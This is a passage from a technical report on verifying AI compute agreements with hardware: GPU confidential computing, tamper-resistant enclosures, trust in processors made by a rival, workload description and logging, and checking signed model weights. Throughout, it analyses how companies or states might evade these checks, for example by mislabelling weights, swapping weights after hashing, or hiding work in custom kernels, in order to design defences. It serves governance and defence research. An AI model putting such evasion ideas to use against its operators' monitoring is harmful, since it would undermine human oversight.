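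Nvidia's GPUs natively support confidential computing, but they work with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD CPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes two ways of moving data between the CPU and the GPU. The CPU can place encrypted data in an unprotected area of memory, called a bounce buffer, from which the GPU copies and decrypts it. Alternatively, the TDISP and IDE standards can extend the CPU's protected environment to the GPU and encrypt the link, which removes the need for the extra copy. Both chips have to support the standards, and any switch between them has to let the encrypted traffic through.

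Since Petrie and Aarne reported the single-server limit, Nvidia's system has grown with each generation of hardware.

| Generation | Largest protected group | Traffic over NVLink |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 GPUs and 4 switches | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Encrypted |

Nvidia left NVLink encryption out of Hopper to improve performance, although attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. According to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Blackwell has dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at nearly full speed. The feature arrived some time after the chips, and a user later confirmed that it worked on a server with eight B200s.

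Eight GPUs still fit in one server, so confidential computing remained limited to a single server until Vera Rubin, which Nvidia announced in January 2026. VentureBeat calls it the first platform to offer confidential computing across a whole rack, and Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin among the supported platforms. Racks that combine Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's Grace CPUs have less support. Super Protocol (2026), a confidential computing vendor, lists them under a separate mode in which customers have to build and secure the host's operating system and all the other software themselves. A large training run on 16,000 GPUs would still occupy more than 220 full Rubin racks, and somebody would have to combine the reports from all of them.

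Nvidia measured how much confidential computing reduces throughput by running Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, on the same type of Blackwell server with the feature on and off. Throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the prompts. Across the seven loads tested, the average loss was about 5 per cent for prompts of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) and about 3 per cent for prompts of 8,192. Nvidia's headline figure of 98 per cent of normal performance is therefore close to the best case. These losses are roughly what Petrie and Aarne guess developers would accept under regulation, but Nvidia tested only inference, so the effect on training remains unclear.

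Outsiders can check only part of this system. For *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent study, researchers had to piece the design together from scattered and incomplete information. Only the GPU's kernel module (driver software on the host) was open source. The researchers ran experiments on it and reported the weaknesses they found to Nvidia, but they offered only reasoned guesses about some parts they could not reach.

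MIRI's essay by Gloria Z, which does not necessarily reflect the institute's views, is more hopeful about using these products for oversight and argues that regulators don't have to choose between privacy and control. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the start-up Tinfoil have designed AI services in which the user's device checks an attestation before it sends any data. An auditor could make the same check to confirm that every request passes through a safety filter, without reading anyone's conversations. Since customers already want private AI, companies have a commercial reason to build most of the technology this requires.

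The argument is persuasive for a regulator dealing with a company that wants to keep its customers' trust. It is weaker for a treaty, where the threat is a government that owns the building and may influence the chipmaker, rather than the dishonest employee a cloud customer worries about. The essay concedes that companies gain little by protecting their products against the most extreme adversaries. Its biggest open question is the treaty partner's reliance on the chipmaker's keys.

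### Enclosures that reveal or resist tampering

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken the protection of current TEEs. Manufacturers respond mainly by limiting what they promise, as Nvidia does with sophisticated physical tampering. Nvidia's *HCC Whitepaper v1.0*, on the H100, lists out-of-scope threats in a separate section. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, aims only to ensure that such attacks are not "economically or logically viable". Newer hardware closes some gaps, and Nertney and Mandakolathur present link encryption as a safeguard against physical attacks on the connection. But an attack that makes no commercial sense may still be worthwhile for a state, so flexHEG designs add a physical enclosure.

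Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use for nuclear material to make a tamper-evident enclosure. Experts have apparently defeated some older seals, but doing so unnoticed on a large fraction of a data centre's chips would be much harder. Such an enclosure probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, which makes it simpler to build.

A tamper-responsive enclosure detects an attack and responds while it is happening. One design surrounds the electronics with a fine conductive mesh and constantly measures its electrical properties, which change if anything disturbs the mesh. Other sensors watch for radiation or sudden changes in temperature, and a battery keeps them working if the operator cuts the power. To protect confidential data, the device erases its keys and stops sending a regular "all OK" signal, so that someone investigates.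 To stop the owner from using the chip outside the rules, the device has to destroy the chip. Charged capacitors could do this by sending a damaging voltage through the chip, and they would suit retrofits. One-time switches built throughout the chip could also destroy it, but they would have to be part of its original design. With any destructive mechanism, a false alarm would ruin an expensive accelerator.

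The enclosure can also supply the key. A physically unclonable function (PUF) turns tiny manufacturing differences in hardware into a secret number. If the device derives its key from the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure's wall, damage to the mesh destroys the key, and the device can no longer sign attestations. This protection needs no battery. But generating the key may take seconds, while active sensors respond in milliseconds. Losing the key also doesn't stop the accelerator from computing. To make it stop, designers could encrypt the accelerator's firmware with the key, but an attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy, perhaps from a single employee of the manufacturer, could use it to unlock every chip.

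The closest existing products are the small security modules that banks and other institutions use to guard cryptographic keys. Level 4, the highest level of the US government's FIPS 140 standard for such modules, requires the strongest physical protection. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at that level, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still judge that nation-states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. Both companies publish little about their defences, which is common in hardware security. This secrecy may slow attackers, but it also leaves a rival government with little reason to trust the enclosures.

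### Cooling and repair

A security module produces little heat, but a B200 GPU can give off 1,200 watts. One option is to place the protective layer between the chip and its cooling plate, where it must be very thin and conduct heat well. The other is to enclose the cooling plate too and let the heat out through the enclosure wall. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool, with radio sensors to detect any change in its shape. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

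Repair is harder because an enclosure is safest if nobody opens it. Large enclosures are quicker to develop because they don't have to fit tightly around one type of chip, but they contain more parts that can fail. In Meta's Llama 3 training run, confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions. An attacker who breaks into a large enclosure also gains access to many accelerators at once.

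The operator could install spare accelerators in each enclosure and leave failed ones in place. This would be easier in an NVL72, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in Google's TPU clusters, where the chips form a grid and a failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

### Which protection suits which adversary

The three adversaries from the first section call for different levels of protection.

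| Adversary | Protection that may be enough | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company subject to domestic law | Existing TEEs with seals and random inspections | Software flaws that look accidental; a few altered chips reported as lost |
| State that cheats in secret | Dedicated secure processor in a tamper-evident enclosure, with foreign inspectors | Flaws planted during design or manufacture |
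| State that cheats openly | Tamper-responsive enclosure that disables the chip | An attack that engineers can repeat on every chip |

A company that wants to cheat can involve only a few trusted employees, since any of them might report it. This limits the scale of cheating but doesn't rule it out. For example, dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the technical changes that let the company's cars pass emissions tests. Petrie and Aarne think TEEs may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to attack the TEEs.

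A state could assign hundreds of specialists to a secret programme, and thousands once it no longer needed secrecy. How much damage they could do depends on how many chips they have to break. They might need only one to steal a model, but they would have to break thousands or even millions to escape a limit on large training runs. An enclosure that takes weeks of laboratory work to open could therefore still help enforce such a limit, even if every attempt to open one succeeds. A software flaw is more dangerous because an attacker who finds one may be able to exploit it across a whole fleet with little extra effort.

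### Trusting a processor that a rival made

If China had to accept reports from American-designed secure processors in American data centres, tamper-proof enclosures wouldn't settle its doubts, because the processors could have left the factory with a back door.

Proposals usually start with an open design for the secure processor. Inspectors would choose finished chips at random, scan them and compare the circuits with the published plans. If 1 per cent of the chips have an altered circuit, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If only one chip in 10,000 is altered, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. Inspection therefore works best against cheating that needs many altered chips, provided the scan can detect the alteration.

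Petrie and Aarne also suggest running some or all of the checks on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the user configures after manufacture. An FPGA's regular structure may make physical irregularities easier to spot. The user can choose among several equivalent configurations, so a saboteur at the factory can't easily predict which part of the chip will do what.

None of this shows whether anyone else has the keys. Anyone with a copy of a chip's private key, or the ability to certify new keys in the manufacturer's name, can produce valid reports without the chip. Each party that monitors production could publish its own list of the chips' public keys, and outsiders could check that the lists agree. This would expose keys for chips that don't exist, but not secret copies of real chips' private keys. MIRI's essay concludes that some trust in the manufacturer is unavoidable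 unless the key comes from the chip's physical properties, as with a PUF.

Another approach is to have several secure processors from different makers perform the same check. With three processors, the device could follow the majority. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of containing a back door, the chance that at least two did would be 2.8 per cent. But the risks may not be independent, particularly if one factory makes all three chips or their designers use the same software.

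Two rival governments may also fail to agree on who should make the third processor. They could instead install one each and accept a report only if both processors sign it. Each government would then have to trust only its own processor to block false reports. But either processor could also block a true report by not signing it, and Petrie and Aarne warn that using several makers may make it easier for a single compromised processor to sabotage the chip. The operator would also be giving its rival's hardware access to the data the enclosure is supposed to protect.

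## The format in which a workload must be described

Even after a secure processor has proved its own integrity, it needs a description of the workload in a form it can read. In the 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues admit that most of their mechanisms require every workload to be in a format that the secure processor can analyse, and that this may be difficult to implement and, in many cases, needlessly restrictive. They suggest an exemption for small users, under which chips that work only in small clusters and exchange data with the outside slowly could run any workload without describing it. The developers of the largest models would still need a format, and nobody has yet built one for this purpose.

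### What the description has to contain

Petrie and Aarne would use a compute graph in which each entry is either a calculation, such as a matrix multiplication, or a data transfer, perhaps to another chip. If each entry names the memory blocks it reads and writes, the secure processor can trace how the contents of any block were produced. Each entry also needs the shape of every tensor (an array of numbers, such as a matrix) and its number format, such as 16-bit floating point.

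The operations could come from a fixed library, or developers could define their own in a general programming language such as C. Letting developers define their own is more flexible, but the secure processor would have to handle arbitrary code written by the party it is checking. Petrie and Aarne think a library could be fairly small because accelerators are specialised. Google's TPUs, for example, mainly support tensor operations, arithmetic and a few functions such as exponentials.

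Measurements of language models support this up to a point. According to *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026), most models share a small set of kernels for matrix multiplication, attention, expert layers and sampling, which is the step that picks the next token. In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025), the five most time-consuming kernels took more than 90 per cent of the time spent reading prompts and more than 85 per cent of the time spent generating replies. A library covering only those five would be enough for a rough FLOP count, but not for a claim that the chips did nothing else, because the developer could hide other work in the remaining 10 or 15 per cent. Sampling also depends on random numbers, so the description must include the random seed to make the step repeatable.

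A list of operations doesn't show which block of memory holds the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that when developers load a job, they declare whether it is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, training data and user data. They would not declare the code separately, since the code they load onto the host CPUs counts as the declaration.

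These labels let the secure processor identify which memory to hash when it compares a model with an approved list, and flag an inference job that writes to the weights after loading them. But the labels may be false. A developer could disguise trained weights as a harmless output, and a cluster can generate its own training data, so a model may learn from data that never entered from outside. The proposal therefore has trusted system software test the labels against the code and data in use.

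Treating the loaded code as the declaration saves developers some work, but somebody then has to show that the kernels on the chip match that code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls this an unsolved problem for a verifier who relies on network taps. It suggests that developers could make this check easier by sending specially formatted information to the taps during the run, which is close to declaring a compute graph.

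### A transformer block as a graph

Most language models are stacks of near-identical transformer blocks. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) lists the main kernels that vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, runs for each block. The table applies that list to a hypothetical block that processes 4,096 tokens at once and represents each token with 8,192 numbers, expanded to 24,576 in the block's second half.

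| Operation | Reads | Writes | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value projection | Input, 4,096 × 8,192; weights, 8,192 × 24,576 | 4,096 × 24,576 | 1.65 × 10^12 |
| Attention | Queries, keys and values, each 4,096 × 8,192 | 4,096 × 8,192 | 0.55 × 10^12 |
| Output projection | Attention result, 4,096 × 8,192; weights, 8,192 × 8,192 | 4,096 × 8,192 | 0.55 × 10^12 |
| Gate and up projections | Previous result, 4,096 × 8,192; weights, 8,192 × 49,152 | 4,096 × 49,152 | 3.30 × 10^12 |
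| Down projection | Combined gate and up result, 4,096 × 24,576; weights, 24,576 × 8,192 | 4,096 × 8,192 | 1.65 × 10^12 |
| Total | | | 7.70 × 10^12 |

The figures for the projections come from the 2*mkn* formula in the first section. The output projection takes 2 × 4,096 × 8,192 × 8,192 FLOP, or about 5.5 × 10^11. Attention has two matrix multiplications, which take about 2.75 × 10^11 FLOP each. The first compares every token with every other, and the second uses the results to combine the values. Small operations left out of the table, such as normalisation, add roughly a thousandth to the total.

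Language models usually let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so an efficient kernel skips almost half of the attention work, and the total falls to about 7.4 × 10^12. If the graph omits this restriction, the count will be about 4 per cent too high.

If two chips share the block, each can perform half of every multiplication, but they have to add their partial results after the output projection and again after the down projection. Each partial result contains 4,096 × 8,192 numbers, or about 67 megabytes at 16 bits per number. The graph would list both exchanges, and an interlock could compare the declared sizes with the actual traffic.

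Training the same block takes roughly three times as much computation as inference, because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two more of the same size to compute the gradients. Unlike an inference graph, a training graph also contains an operation that writes to the weights.

The description is small. A block needs about a dozen entries, including the minor operations. At one kilobyte per entry, the description of a model with 80 such blocks takes up about a megabyte, while the model's 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes.

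### Declaring the work before or during the run

In what Petrie and Aarne call static declaration, the developer submits the whole graph before the job starts. The secure processor adds up the graph's FLOP, tests any other conditions, and blocks the job from starting if it would exceed a limit. If the processor approves the graph, it then confirms that the chip carries out that graph.

With dynamic declaration, the host or the accelerator declares each operation as it happens. The secure processor checks the operation and adds it to a log, then periodically examines the accumulated graph, perhaps whenever the developer saves a copy of the weights. This approach can handle a job whose operations are not known in advance, but it may detect a violation only after hours of computation.

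Dynamic declaration also creates timing problems. Host computers queue kernels ahead of time, and an accelerator may run several at once. If the secure processor reads a block too early or too late, it may reject legitimate work, or miss data that the operator swapped in between checks. Forcing the chip to finish and verify one operation before starting the next would avoid this, but it would slow the chip considerably.

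Static declaration works well for a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues explain in *TaxBreak* (2026) that such a model runs the same graph for each token. Even then, a chatbot's developer doesn't know in advance how long a reply will be, because the model produces the marker that ends it. The developer could declare the graph for one token and a maximum number of repetitions, which gives the verifier an upper limit instead of an exact total.

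Mixture-of-experts models are harder to describe in advance. A small network called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. If a layer has 64 experts and the router sends each of 4,096 tokens to eight of them, an expert receives 512 tokens on average, but may receive anywhere from none to all 4,096.

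In a mixture-of-experts model, the size of each expert's matrix multiplication depends on the router's output, which doesn't exist until the run reaches that layer. If the experts sit on different chips, the amount of data each chip sends to the others also depends on that output. A static graph would need a branch for every possible assignment, and there are about 4.4 billion ways to choose eight experts out of 64 for a single token.

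The expert layer's total FLOP is the same whichever experts the router chooses, so a static graph can still show that a job stays within a compute limit, but it can't predict the individual operations and transfers that the secure processor is supposed to check. Developers can make the shapes predictable by giving every expert a fixed number of token slots, but then the chip wastes work on empty slots and the model skips tokens when an expert is full. Alternatively, the library could treat the whole expert layer as one operation. vLLM already does most of the layer's work in one merged kernel. The graph would then stay fixed, but the routing would happen inside an operation that the secure processor still has to check.

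Reinforcement learning varies even more, since a model may generate thousands of attempts at a problem and then train on the best ones. The number and length of the attempts depend on what the model generates. A static graph for such a job would have to allow for so many possibilities that it would be little help in predicting what the chips will do.

Petrie and Aarne recommend that ambitious research focus on dynamic logging, because they expect it to protect secrets better than manual audits, to be more robust than guessing the type of job from outward signs, and to restrict developers less than requiring approved software would. They say it needs significant research before anyone can deploy it, and suggest using the other methods in the meantime.

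Even an accurate graph may cover only part of a system. The interim report warns that if experts exchange little data, no one can tell from the chips training one expert that it belongs to a larger model. This problem applies more to loosely connected collections of networks than to models like DeepSeek-V3, which route tokens between experts in most of their layers. A rule about model size would still have to account for this possibility.

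### What Rice's theorem rules out

Analysing a program before it runs also has a theoretical limit. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, applies to properties of what a program computes rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it outputs a trained model. If one could, then given any program P, we could write a new program that runs P, discards the result, and then trains a model and outputs it. The new program outputs a trained model only if P finishes, so the checker would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

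The theorem is less restrictive in practice than it sounds. It assumes programs with unlimited time and memory, and it rules out only a checker that is right about all of them. A secure processor can refuse any program it can't analyse. A static graph without open-ended loops is a finite list of operations, so the processor can always add up its FLOP. Petrie and Aarne consider it unclear how much the theorem matters for accelerator workloads.

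The log of a finished run is a finite list containing only the branches that the program took, so a checker can count the FLOP or look for any operation that changed the weights. This can support the claim that the chips did no training last month, but not the claim that the same program would never train a model if it received different data.

A developer might still disguise training by replacing the usual steps with an odd sequence of multiplications that has the same effect. Recognising the disguise may be very difficult even with a complete log, for reasons unrelated to Rice's theorem.

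### Access through a restricted framework

One proposal is to limit what developers can write instead of analysing whatever they write. The chip would accept work only through an approved software framework. The framework could leave out loops that depend on data, so that every job has a static graph. It could also allocate the chips itself and prevent any job from using more than its share.

Some claims would then need almost no analysis. If developers have to enter a model's width and number of blocks, the framework can calculate the model's size from those settings without examining any graph. The invented model above, for example, has 80 blocks of about 870 million weights each, or about 70 billion weights in its blocks.

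Petrie and Aarne point out that this method avoids false alarms because developers have no way to express the forbidden workload. However, developers have to adapt their work to the framework, and somebody has to maintain it for every type of accelerator. Adapting PyTorch, which many developers already use, would be quicker than building a framework from scratch. But its programmers did not design it to withstand attacks by its own users, and a single flaw could let them bypass the restrictions.

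The chip must also use firmware or an interlock to block kernels from any other source, because attestation only shows that the approved framework is loaded. This approach therefore seems better suited to companies that serve finished models with standard software than to researchers who invent new training methods.

### Formats that already exist

Petrie and Aarne list eleven existing tools and formats that a new description language could build on. Four of the most relevant are StableHLO, an operation set shared by several machine-learning compilers; ONNX, a file format for moving models between programs; PyTorch's export function; and CUDA graphs, Nvidia's method for recording a series of kernels and running it again. Their designers wanted to make models portable or fast, not to convince a suspicious outsider.

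| Format | What it records | Choices that depend on data | Custom kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableHLO | Mathematical operations, shapes, number formats and transfers between chips | Branches and loops | A named call to outside code, with no definition of what the code does |
| ONNX | The operations of a model, mainly for inference | Branches and loops | A named operator that the receiving software has to supply |
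| PyTorch export | PyTorch operations and tensor shapes | Only through special operators | A named operator with a declared output shape |
| CUDA graphs | Kernels, memory copies and their order | Limited branches and loops | Any kernel, but as machine code |

StableHLO comes closest to what a verifier needs, because its specification defines each operation and includes communication between chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest using it in tools that translate kernels into workload descriptions. But a compiler turns StableHLO into kernels, often merging several operations into one kernel, and the secure processor observes only the kernels. So the verifier has to trust the compiler or find another way to match the kernels to the StableHLO code.

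CUDA graphs have the opposite problem. They are close to what the chip executes, but a kernel's entry contains only its machine code and settings, not a description of what the kernel calculates. Their use shows that static graphs are already routine. According to *ForgeMegakernel* (2026), vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, replay CUDA graphs by default when generating text.

They usually require fixed shapes, memory layouts and control flow, as Vellaisamy and colleagues note. When a workload is too variable, PyTorch's compiler may fall back to running operations one at a time. This is harmless when the only aim is speed, but a compliance system would need to reject the variable part or log it as it runs.

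The four formats also label memory incompletely. ONNX and PyTorch export distinguish a model's stored weights from its other inputs, but none of the four has a standard field that separates training data from users' data.

Custom kernels are the most serious gap, and developers have good reasons to write them. Generating one token normally takes several hundred kernels, and the chip loses time between them. A megakernel combines all that work into a single launch. *Understanding GPU Megakernels* (2026) describes designs that mix tasks from several operations inside one kernel, some of which choose the order of the tasks while the kernel runs. The kernel in *FlashMoE* (2025) replaces up to 550 separate launches. The log would then contain one entry instead of hundreds of recognisable steps, and the secure processor would have to work out what happened inside that kernel.

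Some kernels also come without source code, including the attention kernels in Nvidia's cuDNN library. *Xtrace* (2026) presents a tool that inserts measuring instructions into such kernels and slows them by 2.1 to 8.3 per cent. Outsiders can therefore observe a closed kernel with a tolerable slowdown, but the tool measures how long each phase takes, which is not enough to establish what the kernel calculates.

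A verifier could deal with an unfamiliar kernel in three ways. Reviewers could approve it in advance and add its hash to a list, though the developer would have to wait. The developer could declare what the kernel is meant to compute, and the secure processor could test this by recomputing some of the results. Or the secure processor could accept the kernel without knowing what it computes and assume that the chip ran at full speed throughout. The last method works for checking a FLOP limit because it can only overestimate the total, but it can't support a claim about what the work was.

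A declaration can be a recording of the workload instead of a graph. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current that a GPU draws during permitted work and trained a monitor to flag anything different. Leaving out the idle periods caused an obvious failure, with the monitor raising an alarm during 99.97 per cent of declared idle time. A corrupt recording was more dangerous, because if the operator secretly trained a model while making it, the monitor could miss later training and raise no alarm on declared work. Graphs probably have the same weakness, since a missing operation should soon cause a mismatch, but a false label that the developer applies consistently may not.

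### How much data a log would produce

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator runs about 10 kernels per second and that a kilobyte is enough to describe each one. A cluster of 100,000 chips working on one job would then add 1 gigabyte to the log every second. A million chips would add 10 gigabytes a second, more than a solid-state drive can write.

Measured kernel rates are much higher. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system at the Chinese company Tencent that records every kernel in training jobs on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. Each GPU produces 10,000 to 100,000 kernel events per minute, or about 170 to 1,700 per second.

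Small models that generate text can run far more kernels per second than this. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B, a dense model with about a billion parameters, needs about 850 kernels per token, and that an H100 took 188 milliseconds to generate ten tokens. That is about 45,000 kernels per second. OLMoE, a small mixture-of-experts model, needs about 9,300 kernels per token but takes about eleven times as long to generate each token, so its rate is nearly the same.

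| Case | Kernels per second per chip | Log for 100,000 chips at 1 KB per kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne's assumption | 10 | 1 GB/s |
| Training at Tencent | 170 to 1,700 | 17 to 170 GB/s |
| Small models generating text on one H100 | About 45,000 | About 4,500 GB/s |

The last row is an extreme case, with small models running one operation at a time on a single GPU. Larger kernels take longer, so the chip starts fewer per second. When Llama-3.2-1B processed a prompt of 8,192 tokens, it used a similar number of kernels but took 586 milliseconds, or about 1,450 kernels per second. The rate is similar for the invented transformer block, which takes 7.7 milliseconds at 10^15 FLOP per second. A dozen kernels in that time is about 1,600 per second. At 40 per cent of that compute speed, the rate is about 600. For large training runs, then, the assumption of 10 kernels per second looks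 too low by a factor of 17 to 170.

The estimate of the total volume is more plausible, because a kilobyte per kernel may be too high. Zhou and colleagues put the raw records at 6 to 60 gigabytes per minute for 10,000 GPUs, although they give only "over 1 GB/min" in their introduction. The 6 to 60 gigabyte range implies about 60 bytes per kernel. For 100,000 GPUs, it would come to 1 to 10 gigabytes per second. These records contain a kernel's name, start time, duration and queue. A compute graph also needs the shapes and the blocks of memory, so its entries would be longer.

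Petrie and Aarne want each secure processor to hold months of logs, so the kernel rate also affects how much storage it needs. At their rate, 90 days of records take up 78 gigabytes per chip. At the rates measured at Tencent, with a kilobyte per kernel, the records take up 1.3 to 13 terabytes.

Repetition should greatly reduce the storage a compute graph needs. In one test, Llama-3.2-1B launched 8,475 kernels with only 77 different names. A training run also repeats nearly the same step many thousands of times, so the secure processor could store the graph for one step and, for each later step, record only that graph's hash and whatever changed, such as the random seed and the hashes of the new data. Zhou and colleagues compress their records far more, from 10 megabytes to 2.7 kilobytes per GPU for each training step, but by summarising how long the kernels took. The summary loses the sequence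 of operations, so it could not replace a compute graph.

Tencent's system, which records every kernel, ran for more than six months and slowed training by less than 2 per cent. But it collects the records through software that the operator loads into its own training job, so a dishonest operator could change them. A secure processor would need to gather the same information from a point that the operator doesn't control. The analysis would also have to be divided among many secure processors, because no single device could store the graph of a large cluster.

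### The cost to builders and developers

Petrie and Aarne estimate that creating an extensible description language and a system for checking it would take about 20 person-years, and that tools to translate accelerator kernels into the language automatically would take about four more. The work would start with experiments on several types of chip to determine which operations the language has to cover and exactly when each kernel changes the memory. The designers would then have to make the language precise enough to check and flexible enough to describe real workloads, but not so flexible that nobody can analyse the result.

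Four person-years may be enough to translate the common kernels in standard libraries, but it seems too little for megakernels and kernels without source code. Engineers would also have to keep updating the tools as developers write new kernels.

Developers who use standard software might have little extra work, since the framework could produce most of the description automatically. The burden would fall mainly on developers who write their own kernels. They might lose speed gains like those from FlashAttention-2, a faster way of calculating attention. When Vellaisamy and colleagues ran Llama-3.2-1B on an H200 with eight prompts of 2,048 tokens each, FlashAttention-2 reduced the time from 303.9 to 95.5 milliseconds. If the rules had allowed only kernels approved before FlashAttention-2 came out, this workload would have taken more than three times as long until somebody approved the new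 kernel.

A better library would define attention by its result and allow any method of computing it. FlashAttention-2 computes the same function as the older kernels, apart from small rounding differences, so it would need no new entry if the checker tolerated those differences. Petrie and Aarne similarly argue that a description language should be simpler to build than a programming language, because it doesn't have to specify how the chip performs each operation.

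An operation that calculates something new would still need a new entry. Under an international agreement, an update might require signatures from several governments, and enough of them acting together could delay it. Even if approval is prompt, a developer that requests a new operation reveals to its rivals that it has found a use for it.

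## Checking that a model is signed and approved

Once a workload description labels a block of memory as the model's weights, the secure processor can hash that block and look for the hash on a signed list of approved models. Software companies have long protected updates in a similar way, and an open standard for signing model files has existed since 2025. Computing the hash is simple, but it is harder to decide what to hash, how to treat a slightly changed version of an approved model, and how much the approval is worth.

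### What the approver signs

The approver could be a regulator, an independent auditor or, under a treaty, several governments that have to sign together. It hashes the finished weights, the architecture, the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) and the code allowed to run the model, then signs the complete list of hashes. Hashing only the weights isn't enough, because the same weights give different answers if the software skips some layers or splits text differently.

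A standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, covers much of this. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a small signature file that lists every file in the model's bundle with its hash. One digital signature covers the whole list, so a change to any listed file makes verification fail. Because the signature is separate from the model, a publisher can sign hundreds of gigabytes of weights without repackaging them.

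Signers can use their existing keys and certificates or a service called Sigstore. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the service issues a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model and records the signature in a transparency log, which outsiders can monitor. A rogue employee of the approver could otherwise sign an unapproved model without anyone else knowing. The log lets the approver spot the signature, but only if somebody reads it and chips reject signatures missing from the log.

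The list has to name permitted models, because an operator could evade a list of banned ones by changing a single weight.

Signing also can't repair earlier damage. In the OpenSSF podcast *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training jobs by corrupting a checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model). If nobody notices the corruption, the developer signs the damaged model.

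### Loading an approved model

When starting a job, the operator declares which approved model it will use, which compute graph it will run and where the weights will be in memory. The secure processor then carries out five steps.

1. It hashes the weights in the declared memory.
2. It finds the result on the approver's list and verifies the signature, using a public key stored in its own firmware.
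3. It confirms that the approval is still in force.
4. It compares the declared graph with the approved one, and confirms that the graph reads its weights from the memory it has just hashed.
5. It signs a statement containing the hashes of the model and the graph, the time and the verifier's nonce.

Tying the weights to the graph prevents an operator with spare memory from loading an approved model for the secure processor to hash and using an unapproved one to do the work. The comparison shows only that the declared graph uses the approved weights, so the secure processor must still test whether the chip followed that graph.

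The operator might also replace the weights after the check. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at start-up and uses that hash in every later statement. This is sound as long as nothing can write to the memory holding the weights afterwards. If a secure processor doesn't fully control that memory, it could keep checking it in the background. At 10 gigabytes per second, it would read an H100's 80 gigabytes in eight seconds, using about 0.3 per cent of the memory's bandwidth. It should read the blocks in random order, so that the operator can't put back the approved weights just before each check.

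A busy service may need thousands of signed statements, and generating a new hardware attestation for each would be slow. *KNOX* (2026), a design for a regulatory sandbox in which AI agents run under supervision, creates a signing key inside the TEE at start-up. A single hardware attestation authenticates that key, which then signs each record with one ordinary signature. The statement also need not name the model, since a regulator may only need to know that the chips held a model from the current list.

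### Checking a model in parts with a hash tree

An ordinary hash requires one device to process the whole file in order, which is awkward for a large model whose weights are split among many accelerators. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets each device check only its own share of the weights.

The approver divides the weights into blocks and hashes each one. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the process until one hash, the root, remains. For four blocks with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄, the calculation is:

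root = H(H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) ‖ H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄))

The approver signs only the root. A device that holds the third block computes *h*₃ and needs just two other values, *h*₄ and H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂), to recompute the root. If the result matches the signed root, the block is genuine and in the right position.

The extra data needed to check a block grows slowly with the size of the model. One terabyte of weights in 4-megabyte blocks makes 250,000 blocks and a tree with 18 levels. To check one block, a device needs 18 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 576 bytes. The secure processors also have to check that their shares add up to the whole model, since blocks can be missing even if every block present is genuine.

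The blocks must match the way operators divide a model. If a block contains complete rows of a matrix but the operator splits the matrix by columns, no single chip holds the whole block. The approver could avoid this by hashing small rectangular tiles and labelling each with its matrix and position.

The weights in memory may also not match what was signed, because OMS signatures cover files on a disk and the software that loads a model often rearranges the weights for the accelerator. The secure processor could hash the files as they arrive and rely on an attested loader to copy them faithfully. Or the approver could publish a second tree for the weights as they appear in memory. The check would then not depend on the loader, but each type of chip might need a different tree.

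### How long the hashing takes

Hashing one terabyte at 10 gigabytes per second takes 100 seconds. A hash tree lets several accelerators each check an equal share of the data in parallel. At the same rate per accelerator, eight accelerators take 12.5 seconds, and the 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack take about 1.4 seconds.

A secure processor built from small general-purpose cores might be much slower. Huawei researchers used four general-purpose cores for cryptography on an Ascend 910A accelerator, and the cores encrypted 6.1 gigabytes per second at best and about 1.6 when they competed for cache memory. If hashing ran at the same rates, one terabyte would take between 2.7 and 10.4 minutes.

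Even a 100-second check hardly matters to a service that loads a model once and runs it for a month. If the operator switches models every hour and the chips sit idle during each check, they lose about 2.8 per cent of their time. The loss is smaller if the secure processor hashes the weights as they load.

### Withdrawing an approval

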